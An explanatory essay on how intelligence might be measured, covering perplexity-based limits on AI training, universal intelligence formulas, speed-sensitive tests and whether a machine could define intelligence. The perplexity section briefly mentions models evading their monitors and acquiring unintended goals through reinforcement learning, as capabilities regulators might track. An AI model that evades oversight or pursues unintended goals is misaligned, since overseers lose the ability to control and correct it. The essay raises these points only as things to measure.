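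Still, nobody can predict from the number what a model will be able to do. Pachocki expects new abilities at a log-perplexity of 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the scale. Similarly, knowing that a computer had an IQ of 500 wouldn't let anyone predict what it could do.

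Equal drops in log-perplexity don't represent equal gains in intelligence either. No model can reach zero, because text is never completely predictable, and Pachocki expects smaller improvements to bring larger gains in intelligence as models approach the unknown minimum. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and seven times as fast after that, by 0.156 a year. We can't conclude from this that the models' intelligence is growing seven times as fast.

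Perplexity is especially odd for comparing machines with people. In 2022, the AI safety group Redwood Research asked people to guess the next token in ordinary web text, and the people did worse than even small language models. By this measure, machines passed us years ago, when they could barely hold a conversation.

### Kaplan's objection

Anthropic's chief science officer replied in December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls pretraining loss, which is another name for log-perplexity, an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. It measures a model before reinforcement learning, so it misses whatever that stage adds. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports Kaplan's comparison of four OpenAI models, which sets their loss beside their scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index:

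| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 predict text almost equally well, yet o3 scores 22 points higher. Most of the difference comes from reinforcement learning, which taught o1 and o3 to reason at length before answering. Pachocki had admitted that such reasoning does not lower perplexity. Perplexity therefore leaves out what a model gains by taking more time and by learning to use that time better.

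A limit at 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let o3 through, though o3 has the higher capability score. But o3 is not better at everything. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of factual recall, GPT-4.5 answered about 62 per cent of the questions correctly and o3 about 49 per cent. Kaplan compares perplexity with the capability score and shows that perplexity misses a lot, but the capability score is also a single number and has gaps too.

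Kaplan has two further objections, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026). A company could stay within the limit without making its model any less capable, by adjusting the training so that the model predicted text slightly worse. A limit on pretraining would also encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to give models goals that nobody intended.

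Comparing models from different companies is also difficult, because the companies divide text into tokens differently and test on different data. Microsoft made one such comparison by using OpenAI's test data and tokenization. According to thezvi, Microsoft's MAI-2 Base model had a log-perplexity of 0.819, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model.

OpenAI never proposed relying on perplexity alone, so the two companies' positions are closer than the dispute suggests. Kaplan wants to track loss along with a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. If each measure had its own limit, nobody would need to add them up. Regulators could stop a model that was too good at evading its monitors, whatever its total score, just as a driving examiner can fail someone for running a red light however well they park.

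## Which definitions of intelligence count speed?

Whether a machine that only thought faster would be more intelligent depends on the definition of intelligence. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) contains 71 definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers. Marcus Hutter, the computer scientist who compiled it with Shane Legg, asked whether the faster of two otherwise identical programs is more intelligent.

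Only nine of the 71 definitions mention speed, time or limited resources. A statement signed by 52 experts includes the ability to "learn quickly". The AI researchers Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum define intelligence as the power to find an adequate solution "rapidly" in what looks like an immense space of possibilities. The inventor Ray Kurzweil defines it as the ability to make the best use of limited resources, "including time", to achieve goals. Most of the others describe learning, reasoning or adapting.

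Legg and Hutter noticed that many of the definitions describe an agent that interacts with its surroundings, pursues goals and adapts to new situations. They combined these features into one sentence, which doesn't mention speed: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They admit that it is hard to call any definition objectively correct, but think theirs is more concise and general than most.

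### A score across all environments

*Universal Intelligence* (2007), also by Legg and Hutter, turns that sentence into a formula. The agent and its environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, and the agent replies with an action. Anything that chooses actions on the basis of what has happened so far counts as an agent, including a person pressing keys. Its score, the universal intelligence measure, is

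Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, which is at most 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight 2^(−K(μ)), so simple environments count most. Σ adds up these weighted rewards over every environment a computer could simulate.

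There are infinitely many such environments, so they can't all have the same weight. *Universal Intelligence* justifies favouring the simple ones by Occam's razor, the principle that the best explanation is the simplest one that fits the facts. For example, almost everyone continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, but its fifth is 58. That answer would be wrong on an IQ test, so people score higher if they prefer simple explanations.

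*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) object on more practical grounds that the 16 or so environments with a complexity of four bits or less would have about 95 per cent of the weight, so a genius who was bad at trivial things would get a low score.

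### A planner and a grabber

A small example with three environments shows how the formula works. The first, from *Universal Intelligence*, is a playground slide. In turn k, an agent at the bottom can rest for a reward of 2^(−k−4), or climb up for no reward and slide down in the next turn. Sliding down in turn k gives a reward of 2^(−k), sixteen times the reward for resting. An agent that always rests collects 1/16 in total, while one that climbs whenever it can collects 1/3.

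In the second environment, the agent has to predict where a ball will land before it lands. In the third, the agent chooses between two identical doors and cannot go back. The left door leads to a total reward of 1 and the right door to no reward.

One agent, the planner, works out the consequences of its actions, but slowly. The other, the grabber, takes the biggest immediate reward and guesses where the ball will land. When they have no information to base a choice on, the planner happens to choose the right-hand side and the grabber chooses the left.

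| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Planner | Grabber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slide | 1 bit | 1/2 | 0.33 | 0.06 |
| Ball | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Doors | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0 | 1 |
| Universal intelligence | | | 0.22 | 0.16 |

The planner's score is ½ × 0.33 + ¼ × 0.20, or about 0.22, which puts it ahead. If it thought a thousand times faster, it might predict the ball correctly 90 per cent of the time, which would raise its score to 0.39. It would do no better on the slide or at the doors, because those tasks pause until it decides.

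The formula doesn't penalize computation. In most environments, an agent could think for a century before each action without lowering its score. Thinking faster can raise the score only in environments like the one with the ball, where time passes while the agent thinks.

*Universal Intelligence* defends leaving the amount of computation out of its definition, arguing that if limited resources are an unavoidable part of reality, a definition doesn't need to mention them. If someone discovered a far more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to call the resulting machines unintelligent just because they used so much computation. We also wouldn't call a rat with human abilities more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. By the same reasoning, a giant lookup table would get a high score if it did well in enough environments, even though it only looked up its answers.

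### Learning in fewer turns

The formula does reward agents that learn from little experience. *Universal Intelligence* compares two agents. One quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per turn. The other explores for 80 turns, earning only 0.2 per turn, and then earns 1.0 per turn. After 100 turns the first agent has 90 and the second has 36, and the second doesn't catch up until turn 640. Which agent does better therefore depends on how much early rewards count, which in the formula depends on how each environment distributes its limited total reward over time. But the agents' progress is measured in turns, so a faster processor would not help either of them learn in fewer turns unless it also changed what they did.

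*Comparison between the two definitions of AI* (Dobrev, 2013) first gives a definition with no limit on turns. It counts a program as AI if it does no worse than a human in any world that allows recovery from mistakes. The program lives forever, so it may take a thousand years to learn to sweep a floor. The human in the comparison has to be immortal too. Otherwise even a program that moved at random would do as well on average, since a human lifetime is negligible compared with eternity.

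Dobrev's second definition limits the program's life to 100 games of at most 1,000 steps each, which rules out programs that learn too slowly. But neither definition limits the computation within a step. A program that took longer than the age of the universe to choose each move would still qualify under both, although Dobrev agrees that this isn't what people mean by AI.

### The highest possible score

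An imaginary agent called AIXI has the highest possible score on the universal intelligence measure. Before each action, AIXI considers every computable environment that fits what it has seen, giving more weight to simpler ones. It then calculates the expected reward of each course of action and chooses the one with the highest.

No computer can run AIXI, because no program can calculate K for every environment. But ordinary programs can get as close to AIXI's score as anyone likes, according to *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015). In the paper's version of the measure, rewards in the distant future count for almost nothing. A program could therefore store AIXI's actions for enough turns and do anything afterwards, though someone would first have to know what those actions were.

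Hutter uses two games to explain an upper limit on intelligence. If the world consisted only of tic-tac-toe, an agent that played perfectly could not become more intelligent. A faster agent would only make the same perfect moves sooner. In chess, perfect play is out of reach, but players can keep getting closer to it. Agents that reach the upper limit can differ only in speed and in the information available to them.

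The first doubt would therefore be correct if people were already close to the limit. Hutter points out that we could then record what superintelligent programs did, play the recording in slow motion and understand it. He doubts we are that close but cannot rule it out. In chess, at least, people are not close to the limit, since they can replay a program's games as slowly as they like and still not play as well as it does.

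A limit on scores also makes "five times as intelligent" harder to define. On a scale that ends at 1, nobody can score five times as much as someone who scores 0.3. Hutter notes that replacing a score I with 1/(1 − I) would remove the limit. Scores of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 would become 10, 100 and 1,000, so the same steady progress toward the maximum would look like an explosion. He finds the original scale more natural, though a tiny advantage on it could still decide who wins a contest.

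Nobody knows where people would be on this scale. *Universal Intelligence* suggests that some learning programs might not be far behind us, because much of the human brain is specialised for processing what our senses detect. In *Human ≠ AGI*, Yampolskiy (2020) argues that the AI systems of 2020, combined into one agent, would have outperformed any individual person on average across all possible problems. That is hard to check, since nobody has ever thought of most possible problems.

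### Changing the reference machine

The length of a program depends on the computer it is written for, so K depends on the computer too. Legg and Hutter call this computer the reference machine. Any universal computer can imitate any other using a translation program, so switching machines changes K by at most the length of that program. But each additional bit of K halves an environment's weight, so a change of a few bits can reverse a ranking.

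Suppose another reference machine describes the doors in 1 bit and needs 5 bits for the slide. The agents behave exactly as before, but their scores change:

Planner: 1/32 × 0.33 + 1/4 × 0.20 + 1/2 × 0 = 0.06

Grabber: 1/32 × 0.06 + 1/4 × 0.40 + 1/2 × 1 = 0.60

The grabber now has ten times the planner's score because it happened to choose the left door. Speeding up the planner would raise its score only to 0.24.

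Leike and Hutter prove that the choice of reference machine can put any agent, including AIXI, near the bottom of the scale. They design an environment in which the agent's first action leads to no reward forever, while any other leads to the maximum. They then choose a reference machine that gives this environment nearly all the weight. Another choice of machine can put any program, even one that does nothing, arbitrarily close to the top.

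*Universal Intelligence* acknowledged that the choice of machine could change the ranking, but predicted little effect on highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural, but it is hard to say what a natural one would be. Requiring a short translation program between the chosen machine and some standard machine doesn't help, because someone still has to choose the standard machine.

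Most people would reject a measure that depended almost entirely on a choice between two doors. I think they would be right, but they would be using their own judgment about which environments matter, and the formula was supposed to make that judgment unnecessary.

Comparing agents environment by environment doesn't avoid the problem either. Alder was more intelligent than the person under any weighting because it did better at all three tasks. Leike and Hutter show that no agent can do better than another in every computable environment, because for every agent there is some environment that rewards exactly what that agent does and punishes any other behavior.

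### A test against the clock

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe think time should matter. They ask how a very slow agent can be as intelligent as a very quick one that gets the same result. They add that if time didn't count, building an intelligent system would seem easier than it is, because trying every possibility would be enough.

Adding time to an intelligence test fairly is difficult. If an agent's score were its total reward within a time limit, an agent barely better than random could win by acting very fast. If the score were the average reward per action, an agent could make one random move and, if it was lucky, stop to preserve its high average. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore discard rewards in proportion to the time an agent is idle at the end of the test. An agent that makes ten moves in the first two seconds of a ten-second test and then stops keeps only its first two rewards.

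They also use only environments in which random moves earn zero on average, so a fast random agent gains nothing from its speed. They leave out environments like the doors, where one choice can make everything after it irrelevant.

Their "anytime test" requires no assumptions about the agent's speed or intelligence. It starts with a very simple environment that lasts a microsecond. Each new environment lasts one and a half times as long as the one before, and is more complex if the agent has just done well or simpler if it has done badly. The examiner can stop at any moment, and the agent's score is its average over all the environments so far.

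Suppose a person earns nothing in environments that last less than a second, and 0.5 in each of the others. The person would earn nothing in the first 35 environments, which together last only about three seconds. A copy who thinks 1,000 times faster would earn nothing only in the first 18.

| Length of test | Environments completed | Person | 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 52 | 0.16 | 0.33 |
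| 1 year | 74 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| No limit | No limit | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The speed-up doubles the person's score after an hour, but the difference slowly disappears if the test continues. These figures don't account for the faster copy getting harder environments sooner, or for the possibility that it might do better in them because it had more time to think. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also describe a version of the test that counts turns instead of seconds, in which a speed-up alone would make no difference.

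Speed also matters under Yampolskiy's definition of general intelligence, because a human lifetime limits what a person can learn. He counts an agent as generally intelligent only if it can learn anything that another agent can. To show that people fail this test, he suggests finding a task that would take a person more than 120 years to learn but a fast computer only seconds. A person who thought 1,000 times faster could learn some of those tasks within a lifetime, and so would be more general by his standard.

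More time would not help with every task, because speeding up a brain would leave its wiring unchanged. Yampolskiy quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who imagines cutting a baby's optic nerve and reconnecting its million fibres in a random order. LeCun is certain that the child would never learn to see as well as other people, because the brain's visual wiring depends on neighbouring fibres carrying neighbouring parts of the image.

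### Learning more from the same experience

The AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that skill alone is poor evidence, because programmers can produce almost any skill by building in enough knowledge or providing enough practice. His definition therefore compares the skill a system gains with its built-in knowledge, its experience and how much the new tasks differ from what it has seen. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get similar practice, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent.

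"Efficiency" here refers to how much experience a learner needs, not how much time. By this standard, a student who needs ten examples to learn a rule is less intelligent than one who needs two, even if the student who needs ten finishes sooner. The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) asks what Chollet means by the word. It treats efficient learning as a sign of intelligence but expresses doubt that everything people call intelligence comes down to it.

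A speed-up could still matter indirectly. If examples arrive at a fixed rate, a faster thinker can think more about each one and may learn more from it. That thinker would count as more intelligent only if the extra thought led to extra skill.

Chollet's test, now called ARC-AGI-1, gives some evidence that it can. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In December 2024, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the tests, reported that an early version of OpenAI's o3 solved 76 per cent of one set of puzzles. With about 172 times as much computation, it solved 88 per cent. Both runs used the same examples, so the improvement came from doing more with them, though some of it may have come from trying more candidate answers.

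ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize previewed in July 2025, replaces the grid puzzles with small games without instructions. The benchmark compares how many actions people and AI systems need to work out a game and win. A player can think for an hour before each action without penalty, but one that tries actions at random does badly, however fast it is.

### One ability among ten

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, makes speed 10 per cent of its total score for artificial general intelligence, which it defines as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of an educated adult. The score covers ten equally weighted abilities, which Hendrycks and colleagues selected starting from a widely used theory of human abilities. Speed here means doing simple mental tasks quickly. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) matches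 this ability to two in the human theory, processing speed and reaction time.

A machine with full marks for everything except speed, and none for speed, would score 90 per cent, so making it faster could add at most ten points. A well-educated adult who already had full marks for speed would gain nothing by thinking a thousand times faster, because the scale ends at 100 per cent. That limit suits the definition's purpose, which is to identify when AI has reached the human level, but it means the definition can't measure how far a machine has gone beyond that level.

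The ten per cent weight given to speed is also a choice. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the human theory supplies the list of abilities but doesn't determine how much each should count. If speed counted for 30 per cent, the slow machine would score 70 instead of 90, with no change in what it could do.

The table shows how some of these definitions would treat a person who thought 1,000 times faster but was otherwise unchanged.

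| Definition | Would the faster person count as more intelligent? |
|---|---|
| Lenat and Feigenbaum: finding solutions rapidly | Yes |
| Kurzweil: making the best use of limited resources | Unclear, because the person would save time but might use more energy |
| *Universal Intelligence*: success across all computable environments | Only if some environments don't wait |
| Dobrev: success over a life measured in steps | No, unless the extra thinking led to better decisions |
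| Hernández-Orallo and Dowe: the anytime test in seconds | Yes, but less so the longer the test |
| Hernández-Orallo and Dowe: the anytime test in turns | No, unless the extra thinking led to better decisions |
| Yampolskiy: ability to learn whatever others can | More general, if a normal lifetime was too short for some tasks |
| *On the Measure of Intelligence*: skill gained from limited experience | Only if the person learned more from the same experience |
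| *A Definition of AGI*: ten human abilities | Only if the person had less than full marks for speed or another ability that improved |

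## Can a machine settle what intelligence means?

The definition of intelligence determines whether a faster thinker counts as more intelligent. Some people say no machine could choose that definition. They may accept that a machine could prove theorems and design drugs far beyond our ability, but still hold that it couldn't tell us what "intelligence" means, because we decide what our words mean.

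### The doubt as an argument

The doubt has no standard formulation, but four premises capture most of it:

1. A machine can exceed human intelligence only by some standard of what counts as intelligence.
2. People set that standard, through how they use the word and what they judge to be intelligent.
3. Reasoning, however good, cannot discover the answer to a question that is ours to decide.
4. If a machine replaced our standard with another, it would exceed us in something else.

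The conclusion is that no machine can settle what intelligence means, and so none could establish that it deserved a score of 500.

Some authors have asserted parts of this. Mark Halpern argued in *The Trouble with the Turing Test* (The New Atlantis, 2006) that our concept of a thinking being is tied first to human appearance and then to coherent replies. He said we accept any human as a thinker on sight, and conversation only shows us how well that person thinks. According to a 2026 passage on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, beauty, value, obligation and virtue all presume human feelings and perceptions, and AI enthusiasts have forgotten this. Intelligence is not on that list, so the passage supports the doubt only if intelligence is more like beauty than like body weight.

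Settling what intelligence means could be any of three tasks: finding out what people mean by the word, finding out what intelligence is, or deciding what the word should mean. The philosopher Sally Haslanger drew a similar distinction in 2000, writing about gender and race. The tasks belong roughly to lexicographers, scientists and legislators, respectively, and a machine could be excellent at one of them and have no authority to do another.

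### What people mean by the word

Turing (1950) opened *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* with the question "Can machines think?" He wrote that if common usage fixed the meanings of "machine" and "think", an opinion poll could answer the question, a conclusion he called absurd. He replaced the question with his imitation game, now known as the Turing test.

Later in the paper, Turing predicted that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". Halpern sees a glaring contradiction in this, because Turing dismisses common usage in 1950 and then appeals to it when he expects it to support him. But predicting how people will talk doesn't require treating their talk as proof. An astronomer in 1600 could have predicted that people would one day say the Earth moves without taking that as evidence that it does.

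Halpern also thought in 2006 that usage was going the other way, since people who said "the computer goofed" knew they were speaking figuratively. Agüera y Arcas (2025), an AI researcher at Google, writes that a growing number of ordinary people accept that machines are intelligent, while experts are more divided. He is content to define intelligent machines, in the anthropologist David Graeber's words, as "computers you can have an interesting conversation with".

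A machine is well suited to finding out how people use a word. Lexicographers do this by collecting examples, and a language model has processed more examples than anyone could read. AI Impacts' *The purpose of philosophical AI will be* describes a project that applied this kind of reading to philosophy. One model searched 1,025 articles for phrases that might name a theory or an argument. It found some good candidates, such as "naturalized moral psychology", and some useless ones, such as "schools of thought". GPT-4o then searched the articles again.

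An accurate report of how people use the word "intelligent" might still leave open what intelligence means. If 55 per cent of people called a chess program intelligent and 45 per cent didn't, a machine could report the split precisely, but the report wouldn't show which side was right. Majorities can also be wrong, as when most English speakers called whales fish. And a chatbot that asks people what they mean by "intelligent" may change their answers, because talking to it is one of the experiences that shape how they use the word.

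### Intelligence as a human response

People could set the standard for intelligence through their responses as well as through opinion polls. In a 1948 report, Turing wrote that how far we regard something as intelligent depends "as much" on our own state of mind and training as on the thing itself. He called intelligence an "emotional concept". The philosopher Diane Proudfoot takes him to mean that it is a response-dependent concept, one whose correct use depends on how suitable observers respond. "Funny" is such a concept, because a joke that could never amuse anyone is not funny, however clever its construction. *Turing's Three Senses of 'Emotional'* gives colour and beauty as other examples.

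Wheeler (2020), in *Deceptive Appearances*, writes the general form as a schema:

x is F if and only if observers of kind O judge x to be F in conditions C

In Proudfoot's account of intelligence, the observers are average people with no expertise in machines, and they judge the machine in the imitation game. She treats passing the game as sufficient for intelligence but not necessary, because Turing allowed that an intelligent machine might fail. The game has two rounds. In the first, a man tries to pass as a woman, and in the second, a machine tries to pass as a human. If interrogators pick the wrong player in 30 of 100 games in the first round, the machine has to fool them at least 30 times in 100 to pass.

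*The Turing Test*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, describes two older interpretations alongside Proudfoot's. Behaviourists say there is nothing more to thinking than behaving as if you think. Others treat success in the game as evidence that the machine imitates or shares the features of the brain that matter for thinking. Some scholars reject Proudfoot's interpretation. Peter Millican, for example, thinks Turing was warning readers about their prejudices, not saying what intelligence is.

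Suppose Proudfoot is right about both Turing and intelligence. A machine then could not make itself intelligent by announcing a new definition, but it could find out which things are intelligent by predicting how the interrogators would respond, much as a comedy writer predicts what will make an audience laugh. A machine that had never laughed might be the best judge of what people find funny and write the funniest jokes.

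The imitation game is less useful for judging whether a machine exceeds human intelligence, because the best possible result is to pass as human. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the hidden player has to add 34,957 and 70,764. The player waits about 30 seconds and answers 105,621, which is 100 too low. A machine with an IQ of 500 would have to hide its speed and accuracy in the same way to pass. Turing saw this problem, noting that a man pretending to be a machine would give himself away at once by his arithmetic, and that machines might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what people do.

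Proudfoot's theory could count a machine as more intelligent than people only if it used a different response from interrogators, such as their opinions about which of two players is cleverer. Average interrogators could probably rank a child and a physicist, but it is much less clear that they could rank two machines that are both far more intelligent than they are.

Wheeler raises two further difficulties for the idea that human responses are all there is to intelligence. The first is that judging something to be intelligent itself requires intelligence, so an account of intelligence in terms of such judgements may tell us very little. An account of red in terms of red sensations avoids this circularity, because having a sensation doesn't require being red. The second difficulty concerns experts. Turing observed that once people can see the causes of a machine's behaviour, they dismiss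 it as "unimaginative donkey work", and he clearly thought this was a mistake. But if intelligence depends only on average people's responses, an AI expert who denies that a machine is intelligent is wrong only because non-experts disagree, which seems the wrong explanation.

Wheeler therefore prefers a version of response-dependence in which our responses only pick out what we are talking about. The nature of that thing then determines what counts as an instance of it, so our responses can be mistaken.

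### What the thing itself is

His example is water, which people first identified as the clear, tasteless liquid that feels wet, and which chemists later found is H2O. In 1975 the philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a distant planet with a liquid that looks and tastes just like water but has a different chemical make-up. Putnam argued that this liquid would not be water, and would not have been water even in 1750, when nobody on either planet could have told the difference. Fool's gold is a real example, since it can look like gold but is a compound of iron and sulphur.

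If intelligence is a natural kind in this sense, the doubt confuses the question of what people use a word for with the question of what that thing is. People chose to use the word "water" for the stuff in rivers, but they had to discover what that stuff was through good reasoning and experiments, and a machine could have done that work.

Temperature is a closer comparison because it comes in degrees. People first judged it by touch, which is unreliable because lukewarm water feels cold to a hand that has been in hot water and warm to one that has been in ice. Thermometers corrected these errors, but different kinds gave different readings. If a mercury thermometer and a water thermometer both read 0 in melting ice and 100 in boiling water, the water one reads only about 26 when the mercury one reads 50. A survey of what people meant by "hot" could not have shown which reading to trust.

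In the middle of the nineteenth century, William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, found a definition that doesn't depend on any liquid. A perfectly efficient engine takes heat Q₁ from something hot and releases heat Q₂ to something cold, and the two temperatures are in the same ratio as the two amounts of heat:

T₁ / T₂ = Q₁ / Q₂

Thomson defined temperature so that an ideal engine running between boiling water at 373 kelvin and a room at 293 would release 293 joules of heat for every 373 it took in, whatever the engine was made of. This definition gave temperature a true zero and let physicists apply the word to the centres of stars, where nobody could feel the heat. They accepted that he was still describing temperature.

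A machine might do the same for intelligence, by finding a quantity that matches our clear judgements, explains why the unclear ones conflict and extends beyond the human range. So far, the definitions look more like the thermometers before Thomson, whose readings varied with the liquid used. The universal intelligence measure ranks agents differently depending on the choice of reference machine, and nobody has found a version that doesn't depend on it.

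Putnam also noticed that speakers rely on experts to determine what many of their words apply to. He couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but when he said "elm" he meant elms, because other people could tell the difference and he was willing to defer to them. He called this the division of linguistic labour, and nothing in his account requires the experts to be human.

Intelligence may have no single underlying nature. Wheeler suggests that what matters is a pattern of computation, since a brain and a chip could share one without sharing any chemistry. Nobody knows which pattern it would be, or whether brains and language models share it. The word "intelligent" might turn out to cover two different things, as "jade" did. In 1863 a French chemist showed that people had been using that name for two different minerals. Jewellers went on calling both of them jade, though they could have kept the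 name for one. Knowing everything about both minerals would not have settled that choice, and a machine that knew everything about brains and computers might likewise be unable to settle whether to call both intelligent.

### Deciding what the word should mean

Astronomers had to make a similar choice about the word "planet". In 2005 they announced the discovery of Eris, a body about the size of Pluto, and had to count both as planets or find a reason not to. The next year, members of the International Astronomical Union voted that a planet must orbit the Sun, be nearly round and have cleared other bodies from the neighbourhood of its orbit. Pluto fails the last condition. The voters already agreed about where Pluto was and how it moved, so they would have needed to vote even with a better telescope.

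Philosophers call the deliberate revision of concepts conceptual engineering. Haslanger's version starts by asking what we want a concept for. She proposed defining "woman" partly in terms of social subordination, because she wanted a concept that would help people identify and fight injustice. People want a concept of intelligence for different purposes. A school psychologist wants to predict who will need help, a zoologist wants to compare crows with apes, and a regulator wants to know which AI systems are dangerous. Each may need a different definition. A machine could work out which definition best serves each purpose, and quite possibly do so better than we could, but this would not tell us which purpose the ordinary word should serve.

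The premise that a machine with a new standard of intelligence would exceed us in something other than intelligence resembles an objection the philosopher P. F. Strawson made in 1963. He argued that replacing everyday concepts with more exact scientific ones changes the subject instead of answering the original question. Herman Cappelen replied in his 2018 book *Fixing Language* that people can keep discussing the same topic while a word's meaning changes. For example, "atom" once meant something that could not be split, but the physicists who split one were still talking about atoms.

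If a machine defined intelligence so that thermostats had it and von Neumann did not, it would have changed the subject. A definition that agreed with us about von Neumann, crows and thermostats, and differed only about ant colonies and lookup tables, would still be a proposal about intelligence. There is no exact point where a revised definition becomes a change of subject. But the doubt that a machine could settle what intelligence means requires every change of standard to be a change of subject, and people don't treat changes in other words that way.

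Cappelen also denies that anyone controls what words mean. A word's meaning depends on how a whole community has used it, on the things they applied it to, and on events that nobody planned. The astronomers could decide how their own journals used "planet", but they couldn't stop other people from calling Pluto one. Saying that the meaning of "intelligence" is ours to decide is therefore misleading, because it suggests that people met and decided it.

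Where somebody does have to decide, being right about the facts is not enough. The computer scientist Peter Wegner, whom Halpern quotes, wrote in 1987 that whether we can say computers understand depends on how we interpret "understanding". He chose to say that they do because it was a more exciting starting point for research. Someone who preferred caution could choose the opposite without reasoning badly.

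A decision also needs authority, which a machine wouldn't have just because it was more intelligent than everyone else. The cleverest person in a country can't pass a law alone. But people can give authority to others, as employers and unions do when they let an arbitrator set a wage. If astronomers or legislators agreed to accept a machine's definition of a word, the machine would have settled the word's meaning for them.

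### Exceeding people without defining intelligence

Even if only humans ever decide what intelligence means, that does not determine whether machines can exceed us by our standard. Chess programs beat every human player, although they had no part in deciding what counts as winning.

In his paper on the singularity, Chalmers shows how to argue that machines will far surpass us without using the notion of intelligence. This helps because intelligence, unlike chess, has no rules, so comparing the two may seem too easy. He needs an ability G such that machines with more of it can build machines with proportionately more still. Programming might be such an ability. He also needs another ability H that people care about, such as medical research, and a link between G and H.

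Suppose that people can build a machine 10 per cent better at programming than they are, and that each generation of machines can do the same. After n generations, programming ability is 1.1^n times the human level, which passes 100 times at the 49th generation. Another ability, such as medical ability, can grow more slowly and still reach any level, however high, as long as a sufficiently high level of programming ability brings that level with it. If medical ability rose by only one unit for each tenfold increase in programming ability, it would have risen by two units by the 49th generation and by three by the 73rd.

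Either assumption could fail. If the gains halved each time, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, programming ability would never exceed ours by more than about 21 per cent. Chalmers also grants that some abilities, such as wisdom, may have little to do with programming. But researchers can investigate these particular abilities without agreeing on what intelligence is. Pinker's charge of circularity also does not apply, because the argument does not use "superintelligence" to explain anything.

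Hutter mostly agrees with the argument but says that Chalmers "cleverly circumvents" a proper discussion of intelligence, and so cannot tell us what a society of ultra-intelligent beings would be like. He imagines people watching such a society from outside. The society would have good reasons to compress its information, and perfectly compressed information looks exactly like random noise. The observers might see a fast-changing mass of machinery and not recognize any intelligence in it. Hutter asks what it would mean to these observers to say that intelligence had exploded.

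This complaint is fair if we want to know what the machines would be like, but it is weaker if we want to know whether they had surpassed us, as long as they still did things we could recognise, such as curing a disease. Someone who didn't understand how the machines worked could still count the patients who recovered. If the machines stopped doing anything we could recognise, we couldn't judge them by human standards, and the complaint would be stronger.

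A machine can exceed our intelligence only by some standard, but that requirement is easy to meet. People have never agreed on a definition of intelligence, as Legg and Hutter's 71 examples show, yet they can still say that humans are more intelligent than mice. A machine could likewise exceed us before anyone settles the definition.

### Why trust the machine's verdict?

A machine might offer a definition of intelligence, and we would have to decide whether to accept it. This seems circular, because we would trust its definition only if we had already judged the machine intelligent, but people face the same problem with human experts. Most patients can't follow a cardiologist's reasoning, so they rely on the results of earlier operations and on what other doctors say. A machine can build up a record too, for instance by finding proofs that a computer can check.

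A machine's good record in mathematics or medicine may not carry over to definitions, because nobody has correct answers to check them against. Suppose two machines each propose a definition of intelligence and apply it to 1,000 cases, and people agree with one another about 900 of them. Both definitions match people's judgments on those 900 but differ on the other 100, which include ant colonies, stock markets and the machines themselves. Their past success is the same, so it can't show which definition to trust on those 100.

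One way people make progress in such cases, without needing much trust, is by finding counterexamples. For a long time, many philosophers thought that knowledge was justified true belief. A counterexample is someone who looks at a stopped clock that happens to show the right time. Her belief is true and she has a good reason for it, but most people agree that she doesn't know the time. Thinking of such an example takes skill, but anyone who hears it can see why it counts against the definition. A machine could find counterexamples to our definitions of intelligence that nobody had thought of, and we could judge each one ourselves.

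A machine could help settle what intelligence means in the ordinary way, by giving arguments that people would be free to reject. This would be harder if the arguments were too complicated for anyone to follow, or if people found them convincing for bad reasons.

### What language models do with concepts

In 2023 Bradley Allen of the University of Amsterdam used a language model to test two revised definitions, the astronomers' definition of "planet" and Haslanger's definition of "woman". Allen gave the model descriptions of things and people from Wikidata, a public database, and asked it to say whether each one fitted the definition and explain why. The model often classified them well, and its explanations helped reveal problems in the definitions or the data. However, it was only applying definitions that people had written.

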